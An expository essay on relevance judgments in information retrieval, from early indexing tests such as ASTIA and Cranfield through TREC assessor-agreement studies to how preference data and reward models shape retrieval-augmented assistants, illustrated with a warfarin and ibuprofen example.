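# Relevance judgments as value choices: from retrieval benchmarks to reward models and retrieval-augmented assistants

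## What relevance, reward models and grounding mean

Information retrieval is the study of how to search a large collection for the documents somebody needs. To compare search systems, researchers must know which documents a good system should find. They learn this from relevance judgments, which are recorded decisions about whether, or how well, a document meets an information need. The assessors who make these judgments are sometimes the searchers themselves, but more often they are readers the researchers hire. Developers of AI assistants now collect related judgments. Annotators rate an assistant's answers or pick the better of two, and the developers train the assistant on the results.

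Retrieval benchmarks and reward models both require somebody to decide whose question it is and what would count as a good answer. Suppose two people search for "warfarin ibuprofen". Warfarin slows blood clotting, ibuprofen is a common painkiller, and taking them together raises the risk of bleeding. One searcher is a woman whose father takes warfarin and has just swallowed two ibuprofen tablets. The other is the hospital doctor who reviews his prescriptions. The search engine returns a one-page patient leaflet, which tells readers to avoid the combination and ring their clinic, and a long study of bleeding rates by dose and age. The daughter would rate the leaflet highly relevant and the study nearly useless. The doctor, who already knows everything in the leaflet, would reverse those grades, and neither of them would be misreading the documents.

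If relatives and doctors would label the same leaflet differently, an organisation that stores one label per document has to side with one group. This is a value choice, a decision about whose needs or which standards count. Facts about the leaflet, such as its accuracy, date and reading level, cannot alone settle whether the search engine should serve relatives or doctors.

Many disagreements come from simple mistakes or vague questions. An assessor who rejects the study because she mistook warfarin for another drug has made an error, and would probably correct it if a colleague pointed to the line. Mizzaro (1997), in *Relevance*, a survey of about 160 papers, describes two studies by O'Connor from the late 1960s. O'Connor suggested that judges disagree when they interpret an unclear request differently, and later offered experimental evidence that discussion between judges can resolve disagreements.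 Talking would help the daughter and the doctor understand why they disagree, but each would still want a different document.

### Topical and situational relevance

A document has topical relevance if it is about the subject of the query. It has situational relevance if it helps a particular person with a particular problem at a particular time. The leaflet and the study are both topically relevant to "warfarin ibuprofen". A guideline on exercises for knee pain is not, because it mentions neither drug, but it may be what the doctor needs, since the man's knee still hurts and he can no longer take the tablets.

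Mizzaro splits the searcher's side into topic, task and context. The task is what the person will do with the documents, and the context is everything else that affects the search, such as what the person has already read and how much time they have. The searcher's side also has four versions: the problem itself, the person's own idea of it (which may be mistaken), the request in ordinary language, and the query in the form that the system accepts. The document's side has three versions: the full document, a stand-in such as a title or abstract, and the information that a reader takes away. Any version of the document can be judged against any version of the problem, on one or more of topic, task and context. That gives 3 × 4 × 7 = 84 kinds of relevance, not counting changes over time, since a document may become relevant later.

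A relevance judgment also involves a judge, who may have incomplete information. A hired assessor who compares an abstract with a two-word query knows little about the daughter's problem, however carefully they read. In 1967 experiments that Mizzaro counts among the most important of their period, Cuadra and Katter identified 38 variables that affect judgments, including a document's style and difficulty. Rees and Schultz found about 40 in the same year, and reported that judges became stricter as they received more information.

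### Rival accounts of relevance

The oldest account treats relevance as a property of the match between query and document. Fairthorne defended a strict version in 1963. He argued that judges should go by the words in the document and the request, because if they consider the individual user, any text is relevant to any request from some point of view. In Cooper's 1971 logical version, a sentence is relevant to a statement if it belongs to a set of premises that together imply the statement or its denial, but no longer imply either if any premise is removed. A document is relevant if it contains at least one such sentence. By this test, the leaflet is relevant to the question of whether the two drugs are dangerous together, whoever is asking.

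Saracevic (1996), in *Relevance reconsidered*, credits this framework with giving system builders a clear goal and a way to measure progress, but criticizes it for leaving out everything about the user except the query. The framework also misses connections that no query expresses. Saracevic (2007) cites a decade of work by Swanson and Smalheiser, who linked medical literatures with no evident connection and derived relationships that clinical tests later confirmed.

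In 1973 Patrick Wilson, a philosopher and librarian at Berkeley, built on Cooper's logical account of relevance by adding a person's concerns and beliefs. Her concerns are matters that she would prefer to stand one way rather than another, and she has beliefs about how they stand at present. Information is situationally relevant if it raises or lowers the probability of such a belief. In Wilson's example, someone wants at least $150 in her bank account and believes it is there. News that a cheque for $175 has bounced is relevant to her, even if she hasn't opened the letter. Relevance in this sense differs from person to person, but once an assessor knows whose concerns count, there is a right answer, and even the person concerned may get it wrong.

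*A Re-Examination of Relevance* (Schamber, Eisenberg and Nilan, 1990) shifted the authority to judge relevance to users. It argued that relevance depends on how users themselves judge the fit between information and need at a given moment, and that it changes with the situation. The article prompted a long line of research into the criteria people use to choose documents. Saracevic is unenthusiastic about the theory, because hardly anyone had denied that relevance changes with circumstances and the article never defined "situation". The practical case is stronger, and a good part of it comes from medicine. Hersh argued in 1994 that topical relevance "is ineffective for measuring the impact that systems have on users", and that impact is presumably what a hospital needs to measure.

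Harter (1992) made a more radical proposal. *Psychological relevance and information science* applies a theory of conversation by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson (not the Berkeley Wilson) to document search. In their theory, an utterance is more relevant the more it changes what the hearer thinks and the less effort it takes to process. Harter concluded that a document is relevant when it changes the reader's state of mind, whatever its topic. If so, every useful citation alters the need that the next one has to meet, and a file of fixed judgments describes a need that no longer exists. Saracevic objects that nobody had tested the theory, in conversation or in retrieval, and that Harter generalised from vague, exploratory needs when many needs, including the daughter's, are definite. Still, the closer researchers come to relevance as the user experiences it, the less they can measure it, a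 real difficulty that Ellis had called the "paradox of relevance" in 1984.

Birger Hjørland, writing in 2002 and 2010, thinks that what counts as relevant depends on knowledge of the subject and on theories about what good evidence is, and that it is a mistake to look for the answer in individual minds. A doctor who trusts only controlled trials will reject a paper that reasons from how the liver breaks down the two drugs, while a pharmacologist might start with it. They disagree about medicine, and asking either of them how satisfied they feel will not resolve that. Saracevic states a more basic hypothesis about subject knowledge, that experts can infer relevance from clues a system would miss, whereas people with little expertise judge much as a machine does. An assessor who knows no pharmacology will probably judge a paper by whether the right words appear.

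These accounts differ on who can be wrong about relevance, which matters to anyone who collects labels. Under Cooper's definition, relevance depends on the text and the logic. Under Wilson's, the user can be mistaken about her own case, while for Schamber and colleagues her judgment is the standard. For Hjørland, a whole profession can be mistaken. An instruction to assessors to "mark the relevant documents" doesn't specify which of these accounts to apply.

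Saracevic declines to crown a winner and sorts relevance into five types that interact.

| Type | Relation between | In the warfarin case |
|---|---|---|
| System | a query and what an algorithm retrieves or misses | the engine puts the leaflet above the study |
| Topical | the subject of the query and the subject of the document | leaflet and study both pass |
| Cognitive | what the user knows and what the document offers | the leaflet is news to the daughter only |
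| Situational | the task at hand and the document | the daughter can act on the leaflet tonight |
| Affective | the user's goals and emotions and the document | clear advice may calm her |

Researchers still dispute whether a document must be topically relevant before it can be relevant in other ways. Soergel holds that it must be on the topic before it can suit the user's understanding, and must meet both conditions before it can be useful. The knee guideline counts against this view, and so does Wilson's example of a student who is studying how young children form concepts but learns more from writings about chimpanzees. Most benchmarks still centre on topical relevance because someone who doesn't know the user can judge it.

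### Test collections and their scores

A test collection is a fixed set of documents, topics and relevance judgments that researchers use to compare search systems. A topic is a written information need, sometimes only a short query. Fuller topics include a narrative, which explains in prose what counts as relevant. The narrative for the warfarin topic might require figures on bleeding and exclude general advice to patients. Its author would then have put the doctor's needs ahead of the daughter's before any assessor read a document.

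The best-known collections come from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992. Suppose 30 systems each search a million documents and return a ranked list for each of 50 topics. Judging every document for every topic would take too long, so the organisers use pooling. For each topic, they merge the top 100 documents from every list and remove duplicates, which leaves at most 3,000. An assessor judges that pool, and everything outside it counts as not relevant. A later system that finds a relevant document outside the pool gets no credit for it. Usually one assessor judges each topic, a practice with roots in the failure of the first retrieval test, where two teams could not agree which documents were relevant.

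The oldest measures, precision and recall, date from a 1955 proposal by Kent and colleagues. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. If a system returns 20 documents, 8 of them relevant, and the assessor found 10 relevant documents in all, precision is 8/20, or 0.40, and recall is 8/10, or 0.80. In Saracevic's reading, both numbers measure agreement between what the system retrieved and what a user, or a stand-in for the user, judged relevant, so the same list can score differently with a different stand-in.

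Many newer benchmarks use nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a system for placing the most relevant documents first. Assessors give each document a grade. The grade at rank i, divided by log2(i + 1), is that document's contribution, and the sum of contributions is the list's DCG:

DCG = grade_1 / log2(2) + grade_2 / log2(3) + grade_3 / log2(4) + ...

nDCG is a ranking's DCG divided by the DCG of the best possible ordering. Suppose the daughter grades the leaflet 3, the study 1 and the knee guideline 0, while the doctor gives them 1, 3 and 2. System X ranks them leaflet, study, guideline and scores 1.00 by the daughter's grades and 0.82 by the doctor's. System Y ranks them study, guideline, leaflet and scores 0.69 by the daughter's grades and 1.00 by the doctor's, so which system scores higher on this topic depends on the assessor.

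Such reversals may cancel out when a benchmark averages over many topics. They will if assessors differ haphazardly, favouring X on one topic and Y on the next. But if doctors judged all 50 topics, having doctors judge another 50 would not help the daughter.

Researchers measure agreement between assessors by overlap, which is the number of documents that all assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. If one assessor marks 10 documents as relevant, another marks 8, and they have 5 in common, then at least one of them marked 10 + 8 - 5 = 13, and the overlap is 5/13, or about 0.38.

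Overlap leaves out the documents that both assessors rejected. Kappa includes them, and corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Suppose the same two assessors judge a pool of 100 documents. They agree on 92 of them, the 5 that both accepted and the 87 that both rejected. Two people who marked 10 and 8 documents at random would agree on about 84, so kappa is (0.92 - 0.836) / (1 - 0.836), or 0.51. With the same marks in a pool of only 20 documents, kappa falls to 0.20 while the overlap stays at 0.38. A report of "92 per cent agreement" on the larger pool would be accurate, even though it describes the same pair of assessors as these lower figures.

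Kendall's tau compares two orderings of the same items, typically the rankings of systems under two sets of judgments. It is the number of pairs that both orderings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical orderings to -1 for reversed ones. Five systems make ten pairs, so if two neighbours swap places, tau is (9 - 1)/10, or 0.8. A swap between neighbours lowers tau by the same amount at the top of the ranking as at the bottom. Tau can be high even when overlap is low, because assessors may disagree about many documents while their judgments still produce similar rankings of the systems.

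### Preference data and reward models

Preference data are records of which of two or more answers an annotator preferred, or of the scores that the annotator gave to each. In the simplest arrangement the annotator reads a user's message and two answers, A and B, and picks one. Developers want something more general than a list of past choices, so they train a reward model, which takes any message and answer and returns a single score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

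P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B - r_A))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if A scores one point higher and to 0.88 if A scores two points higher. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. Because every answer gets one number, the scores always rank the answers in a single order from worst to best, so they cannot reproduce the preferences of a group whose majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

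Suppose ten annotators compare a plain answer to the warfarin question with a technical one, and seven choose the plain answer. The reward gap that fits best is the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85, and the same gap would fit ten people who all leaned slightly towards the plain answer. The three who chose the technical answer may have been nurses. If the data don't record occupation, it is hidden context, meaning something that shaped a judgment but is missing from the record.

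The finished reward model then replaces the annotators. The assistant writes answers to many messages, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because without it the assistant tends to produce odd, badly written text that still gets high scores.

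The judgments in a TREC test collection help people choose between existing systems, so they are good enough if the better system still scores higher. A reward model's judgments are used to train the assistant, so they affect the wording of each answer. A good average over topics is less reassuring for a reward model, because the daughter gets only one answer.

### Retrieval-augmented assistants and grounding

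A retrieval-augmented assistant fetches documents and writes its answer from them. Designs vary, but a typical one has the following steps, each of which involves somebody's judgment of relevance.

1. The assistant turns the user's message into a search query. "Dad's on warfarin and he's just had two ibuprofen, what do I do?" may become "warfarin ibuprofen interaction". The topic survives and the task is gone. Whoever trained or instructed the assistant to write queries decided how much of the situation to keep.
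2. A search engine compares the query with an index and returns perhaps a hundred passages. Someone chose what went into the index. The ranking method often comes from training on relevance judgments, so the assessors' idea of relevance comes with it.
3. A second model, the reranker, scores those passages again and keeps five or ten. Its training labels may come from people or from an LLM judge, a language model that judges relevance or compares answers in place of a person.
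4. The software places the surviving passages in the assistant's input along with instructions. The designers decide how many passages to allow, in what order, and whether a health service's page should outrank a journal article.
5. The assistant writes the answer. Its habits in using some passages, passing over others and handling conflicts between them come partly from training against a reward model, and so from annotators' preferences.
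6. The assistant attaches citations, and assessors or an LLM judge may later check a sample of answers. Somebody has to tell them whether to reward completeness, brevity, caution or the reputation of the source.

Grounding means tying what an answer says to sources that support it. It is narrower than relevance and easier to check. If the assistant tells the daughter that patients on both drugs had more bleeding, and cites the study, a reader can check the claim against the study. But the claim may be supported and still not tell her what she needed to know, which is whether to ring the clinic tonight. Someone also has to set a standard for what counts as support, because the study describes a group of patients and a checker must decide how far its findings can be applied to her father.

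## The first retrieval test and the one-judge rule

In June 1953 the US Armed Services Technical Information Agency (ASTIA) approved a comparison of two ways to index its reports. Its own staff used subject headings, ready-made phrases that a searcher looks up in a catalogue. *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages* (Cleverdon, 1991) traces the rival method to Mortimer Taube, a government librarian who had found that some 40,000 headings in a large catalogue were made from only about 7,000 different words. Taube proposed indexing documents under single words and letting searchers combine them, a method that became known as Uniterm. His company, Documentation Inc., indexed 15,000 ASTIA reports this way, while ASTIA's staff gave the same reports their usual headings. Each team then searched its own index to answer the same 98 requests, which ASTIA had received in its normal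 work, and judged for itself which reports were relevant.

The two teams could not agree on which reports were relevant. According to Saracevic's *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (2008), one team judged 2,200 reports relevant, including 1,640 that the other had not. The other team judged 1,998 relevant, including 980 that the first had not. The teams went through each other's lists and accepted some more reports, but agreement reached only 30.9 per cent, and the test did not continue.

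These counts cannot all be right. Taking each team's unshared reports from its total should leave the same number of shared reports both times, but it leaves 560 for one team and 1,018 for the other. The overlap is 18 per cent with the first number and 28 per cent with the second. Gull (1956), in *Seven years of work on the organization of materials*, published the original account, and an abstract of it in the National Bureau of Standards' *Evaluation of Information Systems* (1967) gives figures that do add up:

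| Reports | Number |
|---|---|
| Both teams listed | about 580 |
| Documentation Inc. listed, ASTIA later accepted | 492 |
| ASTIA listed, Documentation Inc. later accepted | 318 |
| ASTIA listed, Documentation Inc. rejected | 1,089 |
| Documentation Inc. listed, ASTIA rejected | 488 |

On these figures, the overlap was 20 per cent (580/2,967) before the teams compared lists and 47 per cent (1,390/2,967) afterwards. The 980 in Saracevic's account matches the abstract (492 + 488), but the 30.9 per cent does not, and this discrepancy is unresolved.

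The 20 per cent is weak evidence about judgment, because a team could not judge a report that its search had missed. ASTIA's searchers missed the 492 reports for reasons such as not trying every suitable heading, or giving up on a heading with too many cards. Documentation Inc. missed its 318 partly through clerical errors in posting numbers. Each team conceded these mistakes once it saw the other's list. That left 1,577 reports that one team thought relevant and the other, after looking again, did not.

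The winner depended on how those 1,577 reports were judged. If only the 1,390 agreed reports count as relevant, Documentation Inc. found 77 per cent of them and ASTIA 65 per cent. By ASTIA's judgments, there were 2,479 relevant reports, of which ASTIA found 80 per cent and Documentation Inc. 43 per cent. By Documentation Inc.'s judgments, there were 1,878, of which it found 83 per cent and ASTIA 48 per cent. Each index won easily when its own team judged relevance, and both teams had an interest in the result.

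Somebody suggested sending both lists to the people who had made the requests, but nobody sent them. The requesters' answers might also have shown whether the written requests expressed what they wanted, and whether the lists had changed their minds about it. Cleverdon remembered "a total failure to agree", which Gull's counts contradict. He also wrote that after two days of meetings the teams were still arguing about what the first question meant. If he was right about that, some of the disagreement came from the wording of the requests, which only the requesters could have clarified.

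### Cranfield I: one right document per question

Cleverdon was the librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England. In 1957 he won a grant from the US National Science Foundation to compare four indexing systems, including Uniterm, on 18,000 aeronautics papers. He knew about the ASTIA test and designed his own so that nobody would need to judge relevance. Several hundred people in 58 organisations wrote questions, each based on one paper in the collection, called its source document. A search succeeded if it found that paper.

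This left his staff nothing to argue over, since anyone could check whether a search had found the paper. Uniterm found the source document for 82 per cent of questions, an alphabetical subject index for 81.5, the Universal Decimal Classification for 75.6, and a specially built "facet" classification, which describes a paper by combining separate aspects of its subject, for 73.8. Cleverdon's staff concluded that no system was clearly superior.

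Don Swanson thought that the design had all but guaranteed this result. In a 1965 criticism, which the National Bureau of Standards also summarised, he argued that people wrote the questions with a paper in front of them and tended to reuse its words, often those of the title. He compared 100 questions with the titles of their source documents and estimated that simple word matching would have found 85 per cent of the documents. Any index that covered the words in titles would therefore do about as well as any other. Because copying a title takes little time or expertise, Swanson thought this also explained why Cranfield found little benefit from spending more than four minutes on indexing a paper, and why indexers without technical training had done as well as those with it.

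Allen Kent, one of the researchers who had proposed precision and recall, made the simpler objection that real searchers usually have not seen the document they need. Swanson added that one document is usually not the only useful answer. Cleverdon's staff ran a small check with other documents, taking 359 references from outside bibliographies and rating 120 of them relevant. But Swanson could not tell why they had rejected the other 239, or whether they had read more than the titles.

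Cleverdon himself called the source-document method crude, but argued that neither Swanson nor anyone else had found another practical way to avoid the problem of deciding relevance. He also pointed to similar results from a trial on a working industrial catalogue. That trial also used source documents, so it does not answer Swanson's objection.

A further test shows how much depended on the choice. Cleverdon's staff compared their facet catalogue with an index of metallurgical papers at Western Reserve University in Ohio. This time they also graded other documents, some as relevant as the source document and some less so. The abstracts in the National Bureau of Standards bibliography give recall under three definitions:

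| Documents that count as relevant | Western Reserve recall | Cranfield recall |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents only | 82.4% | 90.3% |
| Also those judged equally relevant | 81.4% | 85.3% |
| Also those judged somewhat relevant | 75.8% | 69.5% |

John Sharp reviewed the results in 1964 and argued that the last row came closest to real searching, so Western Reserve had the better system, at least for recall. Cranfield still had nearly twice the precision on that row, 33.7 per cent against 17.7. A metallurgist who wanted everything of possible interest might have preferred Western Reserve's index, and one who wanted a short list would have preferred Cranfield's. The source-document rule settled this choice in advance, because it scored each search on a single document and ignored the rest.

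### Cranfield II: the author of the question as judge

For his second large test, in the 1960s, Cleverdon went back to human judgment and had the people who asked the questions do the judging. He wrote to about 200 researchers who had recently published papers. Each stated the problem behind their paper as a question, added other questions that had come up during the work, and graded the paper's references from 1 to 5 for each question. The cited references made up a collection of 1,400 documents.

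The grades referred to the author's own research. Grade 1 meant that the reference completely answered the question. Grade 2 meant that without the reference, the research would have been impracticable or taken considerably more work, and grade 5 meant that the reference was of no interest. Grade 2 is close to situational relevance because it depended on whether the document had mattered to a particular project.

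Measuring recall also requires judgments on documents that an author had not cited. Six students spent three months screening the collection against 279 questions, a total of 390,600 question-document pairs. If they worked five days a week, each got through about a thousand pairs a day. Cleverdon's staff sent the possible matches to the authors for a final decision, but the authors never saw what the students had rejected. A document whose relevance only a specialist would notice was therefore likely to be rejected at this stage and recorded as not relevant.

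In 1971 Swanson and Stephen Harter criticised the test in the same issue of *Library Quarterly*. Swanson argued that the way Cleverdon's staff had obtained the judgments had again influenced the results, and Harter's article examined the assessments themselves. Cleverdon could already reply with results from *The effect of variations in relevance assessments in comparative experimental tests* (1970), in which three new sets of judgments left the order of 19 indexing methods almost unchanged. Later studies of other collections mostly agree that changing the judge has little effect on how systems rank.

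In *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness* (1996), Harter argued that researchers had known for decades how much relevance judgments vary but had hardly studied how this affects measured performance. He discounted most of the few existing studies because they did not deal with the factors that influence real users. Saracevic thinks Harter went too far, since the experiments are few but do contain data. Harter's point about real users is harder to dismiss. For example, Cleverdon's 1970 check on Cranfield II had three aerodynamics experts judge relevance to questions from aerodynamics researchers. It tested whether one specialist could stand in for another, but could not show what would happen if the judges had a different purpose.

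### Experiments on the judges

The failure of the ASTIA test also led researchers to study the judges. In 1964 Resnick and Savage asked 46 technical professionals to mark which of 34 reports and patent disclosures were relevant to their own interests, and to do so again a month later. Separate groups saw the full documents, abstracts, titles or citations. People who read the full documents agreed with their own earlier judgments 54 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for abstracts, 63 per cent for titles and 70 per cent for citations.

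Surprisingly, the judges with the most to read were the least consistent. The groups were small, so they may have contained different sorts of people, but a full report also gives a reader more reasons to accept or reject it. The judges' interests could have shifted in a month, so a changed decision was not necessarily a mistake, but relying on one judge still does not guarantee the same decision a month later.

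Rees and Schultz, in 1967, varied the judges' profession and the imagined use of the documents. They took 16 documents connected with a real research project on diabetes and asked 153 people to judge how relevant each was to three stages of the project. Saracevic (2007) credits them with starting the study of how relevance changes as a piece of work moves forward. His 2008 review reports how far the members of each group agreed with one another:

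| Group | Judges | Agreement within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Medical experts who did research | 14 | 58% |
| Medical experts who did not | 14 | 56% |
| Scientists | 29 | 55% |
| Hospital residents | 25 | 51% |
| Medical students | 29 | 50% |
| Medical librarians who did searches | 21 | 44% |
| Medical librarians who did not | 21 | 40% |

Research experience made a difference of two percentage points among the medical experts, and search experience made a difference of four among the librarians, but the gap between the two professions was much wider. That fits the idea that experts notice clues to relevance that others miss. The medical experts agreed with each other more, but this doesn't show that they were right. For example, a panel of hospital doctors might agree almost perfectly that the daughter's warfarin leaflet is of little use.

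In the same year, Cuadra and Katter looked at training within one subject. They had 230 psychology students, from final-year undergraduates to postgraduates, rate nine journal abstracts against eight short statements of what somebody needed to know. They divided the students into four levels of experience and measured the correlation between different judges' ratings, where 1 is perfect correspondence and 0 is none. From the least experienced level to the most, the correlations were .41, .41, .49 and .44. Squaring these shows that one judge's ratings could predict between 17 and 24 per cent of the variation in another's.

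More training in psychology hardly increased agreement, and the most experienced students agreed slightly less than those one level below. This is weak support for Saracevic's hypothesis that expertise makes judges more consistent. The finding is compatible with the results of Rees and Schultz if being inside or outside a field matters most and another year or two of study makes little difference. But the short statements may also have limited agreement at every level by leaving experts as well as beginners to guess at the purpose.

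The three experiments used different measures, so their figures do not show that colleagues who agree at 58 per cent are more reliable than a person who agrees with herself at 54 per cent. The figures also do not distinguish disagreements caused by slips from those caused by different standards. A second look, like the one the ASTIA and Documentation Inc. teams took, might have separated the two.

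### One judge per question

Retrieval researchers drew a practical conclusion from this, which Saracevic puts as "Never, ever use more than a single judge". The standard for a question should come from one person, or from one object such as a source document. He adds that no test ever does otherwise. This is an exaggeration, since he himself describes a 1991 collection of papers on cystic fibrosis with four separate sets of judgments for researchers to use singly or together, but it is a fair description of ordinary practice. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, a 2024 paper by Ian Soboroff, explains that in TREC the person who invented a topic reviews the pooled documents and decides which are relevant, and it mentions no second judge.

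The one-judge rule has an arithmetical reason behind it as well as a diplomatic one. Overlap is the number of documents that every judge accepts as relevant, divided by the number that at least one judge accepts. Adding a judge can only lower the first number or leave it unchanged, and can only raise the second or leave it unchanged. Overlap can therefore only fall or stay the same as the panel grows, and Saracevic reports that it falls quickly. Organisers who ask more judges get less agreement, and must then decide whether a document needs a unanimous vote, a majority or a single vote to count as relevant.

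The rule does not specify who the one judge should be. Saracevic distinguishes four sources of judgments: the person who asked the question, a specialist standing in for that person, an information professional such as a librarian, and a bystander such as a student hired for the task. Researchers use the first least because it is the hardest to arrange. Wilfrid Lancaster, a former member of Cleverdon's team, used it in a 1969 evaluation of MEDLARS, the US National Library of Medicine's search service. He followed 299 real requests over a year and had the requesters judge the articles. Because the judges were the requesters, Lancaster could use their reasons for rejecting articles to work out what had gone wrong. He traced 17 per cent of the unwanted articles to poor communication between the user and the service. In those cases, a hired assessor working from the same written request could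 easily have marked the article as relevant.

With one judge, every document in the file has one label, so anyone can calculate precision and recall without first resolving disagreements between judges. Other researchers can also reuse the file, as Gerard Salton did when he tested his SMART retrieval system on the Cranfield II collection. They then treat the aeronautics authors' decisions about their own projects as the right answers. The rule prevents a deadlock like the one in the ASTIA test, but it requires choosing whose judgment counts before anyone has looked at a document.

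A single set of labels doesn't record how the judge understood the question, what she wanted the documents for, which decisions she hesitated over, whether she would make them again, or what a second judge would have objected to. If ASTIA's staff had been the only judges in 1953, the 1,089 reports that Documentation Inc. rejected would have been filed as relevant, with nothing to distinguish them from the 580 that both teams had listed. Subject headings would have scored 80 per cent and Uniterm 43, and a later reader would have had no reason to suspect that anyone disagreed.

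## TREC-4 and TREC-6: different judges, same ranking of systems

In TREC-4, in 1995, 33 systems searched for documents on 49 topics. As usual in TREC, only the person who wrote each topic judged the results. Ellen Voorhees of NIST ran two experiments to find out whether judgments by other assessors would have changed the ranking of the systems. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), she concluded that the ranking would hardly have changed, although the assessors disagreed about many documents.

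### Three assessors per topic

For each TREC-4 topic, two more TREC assessors independently judged documents from the pool, producing two sets of judgments, called A and B here. According to NIST, 14 assessors took part in all, and some judged more topics than others. For each topic, they judged up to 200 documents that the topic's author had accepted and up to 200 that the author had rejected, chosen at random if there were more. Voorhees dropped one topic because set A contained no relevant documents for it, leaving 48.

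*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), a re-analysis of the same data, gives her overlap figures as 0.421 between the topic's author and A, and 0.494 between the author and B. Saracevic reports a mean overlap of 0.30 for all three.

The assessors disagreed much more on some topics. Students discussing Voorhees's paper on a course blog quote the case of Topic 219 (*26-Sep Voorhees. Variations in relevance judgments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, 2013). The topic's author judged 133 documents relevant. One of the other two assessors rejected 78 of them, and the other rejected all 133 but accepted a document that the author had not.

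The students also asked about her remark that people agree with one another at about 65 per cent precision and 65 per cent recall. If two assessors accept 100 documents each and have 65 in common, each scores 65 per cent on both measures against the other's judgments, and their overlap is 65/135, or 0.48. A system that scored well above 65 per cent on both would match one assessor more closely than another person could.

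The re-analysis suggests that the true overlap was lower. A and B judged about 91 per cent of the documents that the authors had accepted but only 14 per cent of those they had rejected, so the sample missed most cases where A or B would have accepted a document that the author had rejected. Scaling the sample up to the whole pool lowers the overlap to 0.295 for A and 0.350 for B.

### Mixing the judgments

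With three sets of judgments for each of 48 topics, Voorhees could build a complete file of judgments by choosing one of the three assessors for each topic. There are 3^48 such files, about 8 × 10^22, and she drew 100,000 of them at random. She also used the authors' original file, a union file, in which a document is relevant if any of the three assessors accepted it, and an intersection file, in which it is relevant only if all three did.

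She then ranked the 33 systems under each file by mean average precision. A system's average precision on a topic is the sum of the precision at the rank of each relevant document, with zero for each one it missed, divided by the number of relevant documents. The mean over all topics is the system's overall score. If an assessor accepts three documents, and a system ranks one of them first, another third and misses the last, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 0)/3, or 0.56. The same list scores 1.00 if a stricter assessor accepts only the document in first place, and 0.33 if she accepts only the one in third.

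These scores changed from file to file, but they mostly rose or fell together, so the ranking of systems changed little. NIST's *Consistency*, a slide about the experiment, gives the mean Kendall's tau between rankings from different files as 0.938. Since 33 systems make 528 pairs, this means that two files put about 16 pairs, or 3 per cent, in opposite orders. Later summaries give other figures. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), which repeats the experiment on newer data, lists a tau of 0.890 for her work, and *Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016) gives a range from 0.89 to 0.95 for her two experiments together. Even at 0.89, two files would put only about one pair in eighteen in opposite orders.

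Voorhees also calculated the probability of a swap for each pair of systems and plotted it against the difference between their scores. Swaps were rare, and automatic systems seemed more stable than "manual" ones, in which a person helped with the search. The course blog mentions both the plot and this difference in stability. A person who writes queries by hand has her own idea of what the topic means, so her results may gain or lose more when the assessor's idea changes.

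The 100,000 files are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, but they can still represent the whole set, just as an opinion poll of a thousand people can describe a large country. The way she mixed the judgments is a bigger limitation. Two files drawn at random use the same assessor, and so have identical judgments, on about a third of the topics (16 of the 48), which raises tau. Random mixing also breaks up any consistent difference between assessors. If one assessor always preferred technical documents, her judgments would be scattered through the files, and no file would show what happens when everyone judges as she does.

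The union and intersection files are a better test of this because they make the standard more lenient or stricter on every topic at once. In the slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees reports highly correlated rankings from individual and group opinions, and also with other query sets, measures and groups of assessors. But all three TREC-4 assessors did the same job for the same organisation.

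### Judges from another institution

For TREC-6, in 1997, a team from the University of Waterloo in Canada made its own relevance judgments while preparing its entry. The team wrote queries, judged the top results and revised the queries. By the end it had judged more than 13,000 documents for the 50 topics. Voorhees used these judgments to rank 74 systems and compared the result with the ranking based on the NIST assessors' judgments.

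The Waterloo team graded documents as relevant, not relevant or "iffy", and Voorhees counted the iffy ones as not relevant. The overlap with NIST's judgments was 0.33, about the same as in the re-analysed TREC-4 data, and the two sets of judgments again produced nearly the same ranking of systems.

This is stronger evidence than the mixed files, because the Waterloo assessors worked elsewhere and under different conditions. However, they had chosen which documents to judge through their own searches, so nobody can extrapolate the overlap to the whole pool. They were also competitors, but by the course blog's account, Waterloo's system came first under NIST's judgments too, so its rank did not depend on its own team's labels.

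Voorhees left topics with fewer than five relevant documents out of part of the analysis. If a topic has only one relevant document, moving it from first place to second cuts a system's average precision from 1.00 to 0.50, and a few such topics can disturb the whole ranking of systems. One student objected that anyone could confirm a hypothesis by removing the awkward cases. Voorhees had a sound statistical reason, but people often search for something that only one or two documents can supply, and the stability result is less secure for those searches.

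### Why the ranking is stable

Voorhees examined three explanations that Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton had proposed in 1968:

- Researchers average the results over many topics.
- Assessors disagree mostly about borderline documents, and systems tend to rank these below the documents that everyone accepts.
- Precision and recall depend on how relevant and non-relevant documents are placed relative to each other, so a few changed labels may make little difference to the order as a whole.

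The re-analysis of the TREC data supports the point about borderline documents. In TREC-4, when one assessor accepted a document that many systems had ranked near the top, a second assessor almost always accepted it too. When the document was low in the rankings, the second assessor was about as likely to reject it as to accept it. Average precision gives more weight to documents near the top, where the assessors agreed more often. The pattern varied a good deal between topics, though, and a few topics didn't show it.

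Averaging is easier to show with numbers. Suppose that system X really is better than system Y by 0.03 on average. On any one topic, changing the assessor moves the gap between them up or down, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the shifts on different topics are independent, the standard deviation of the mean shift over 50 topics is

0.10 / √50 = 0.014

If the shifts are normally distributed, a new assessor would reverse a gap of 0.03 on a single topic 38 per cent of the time, but the same gap averaged over 50 topics less than 2 per cent of the time. Assessors can therefore disagree about which system is better on many individual topics and still agree overall.

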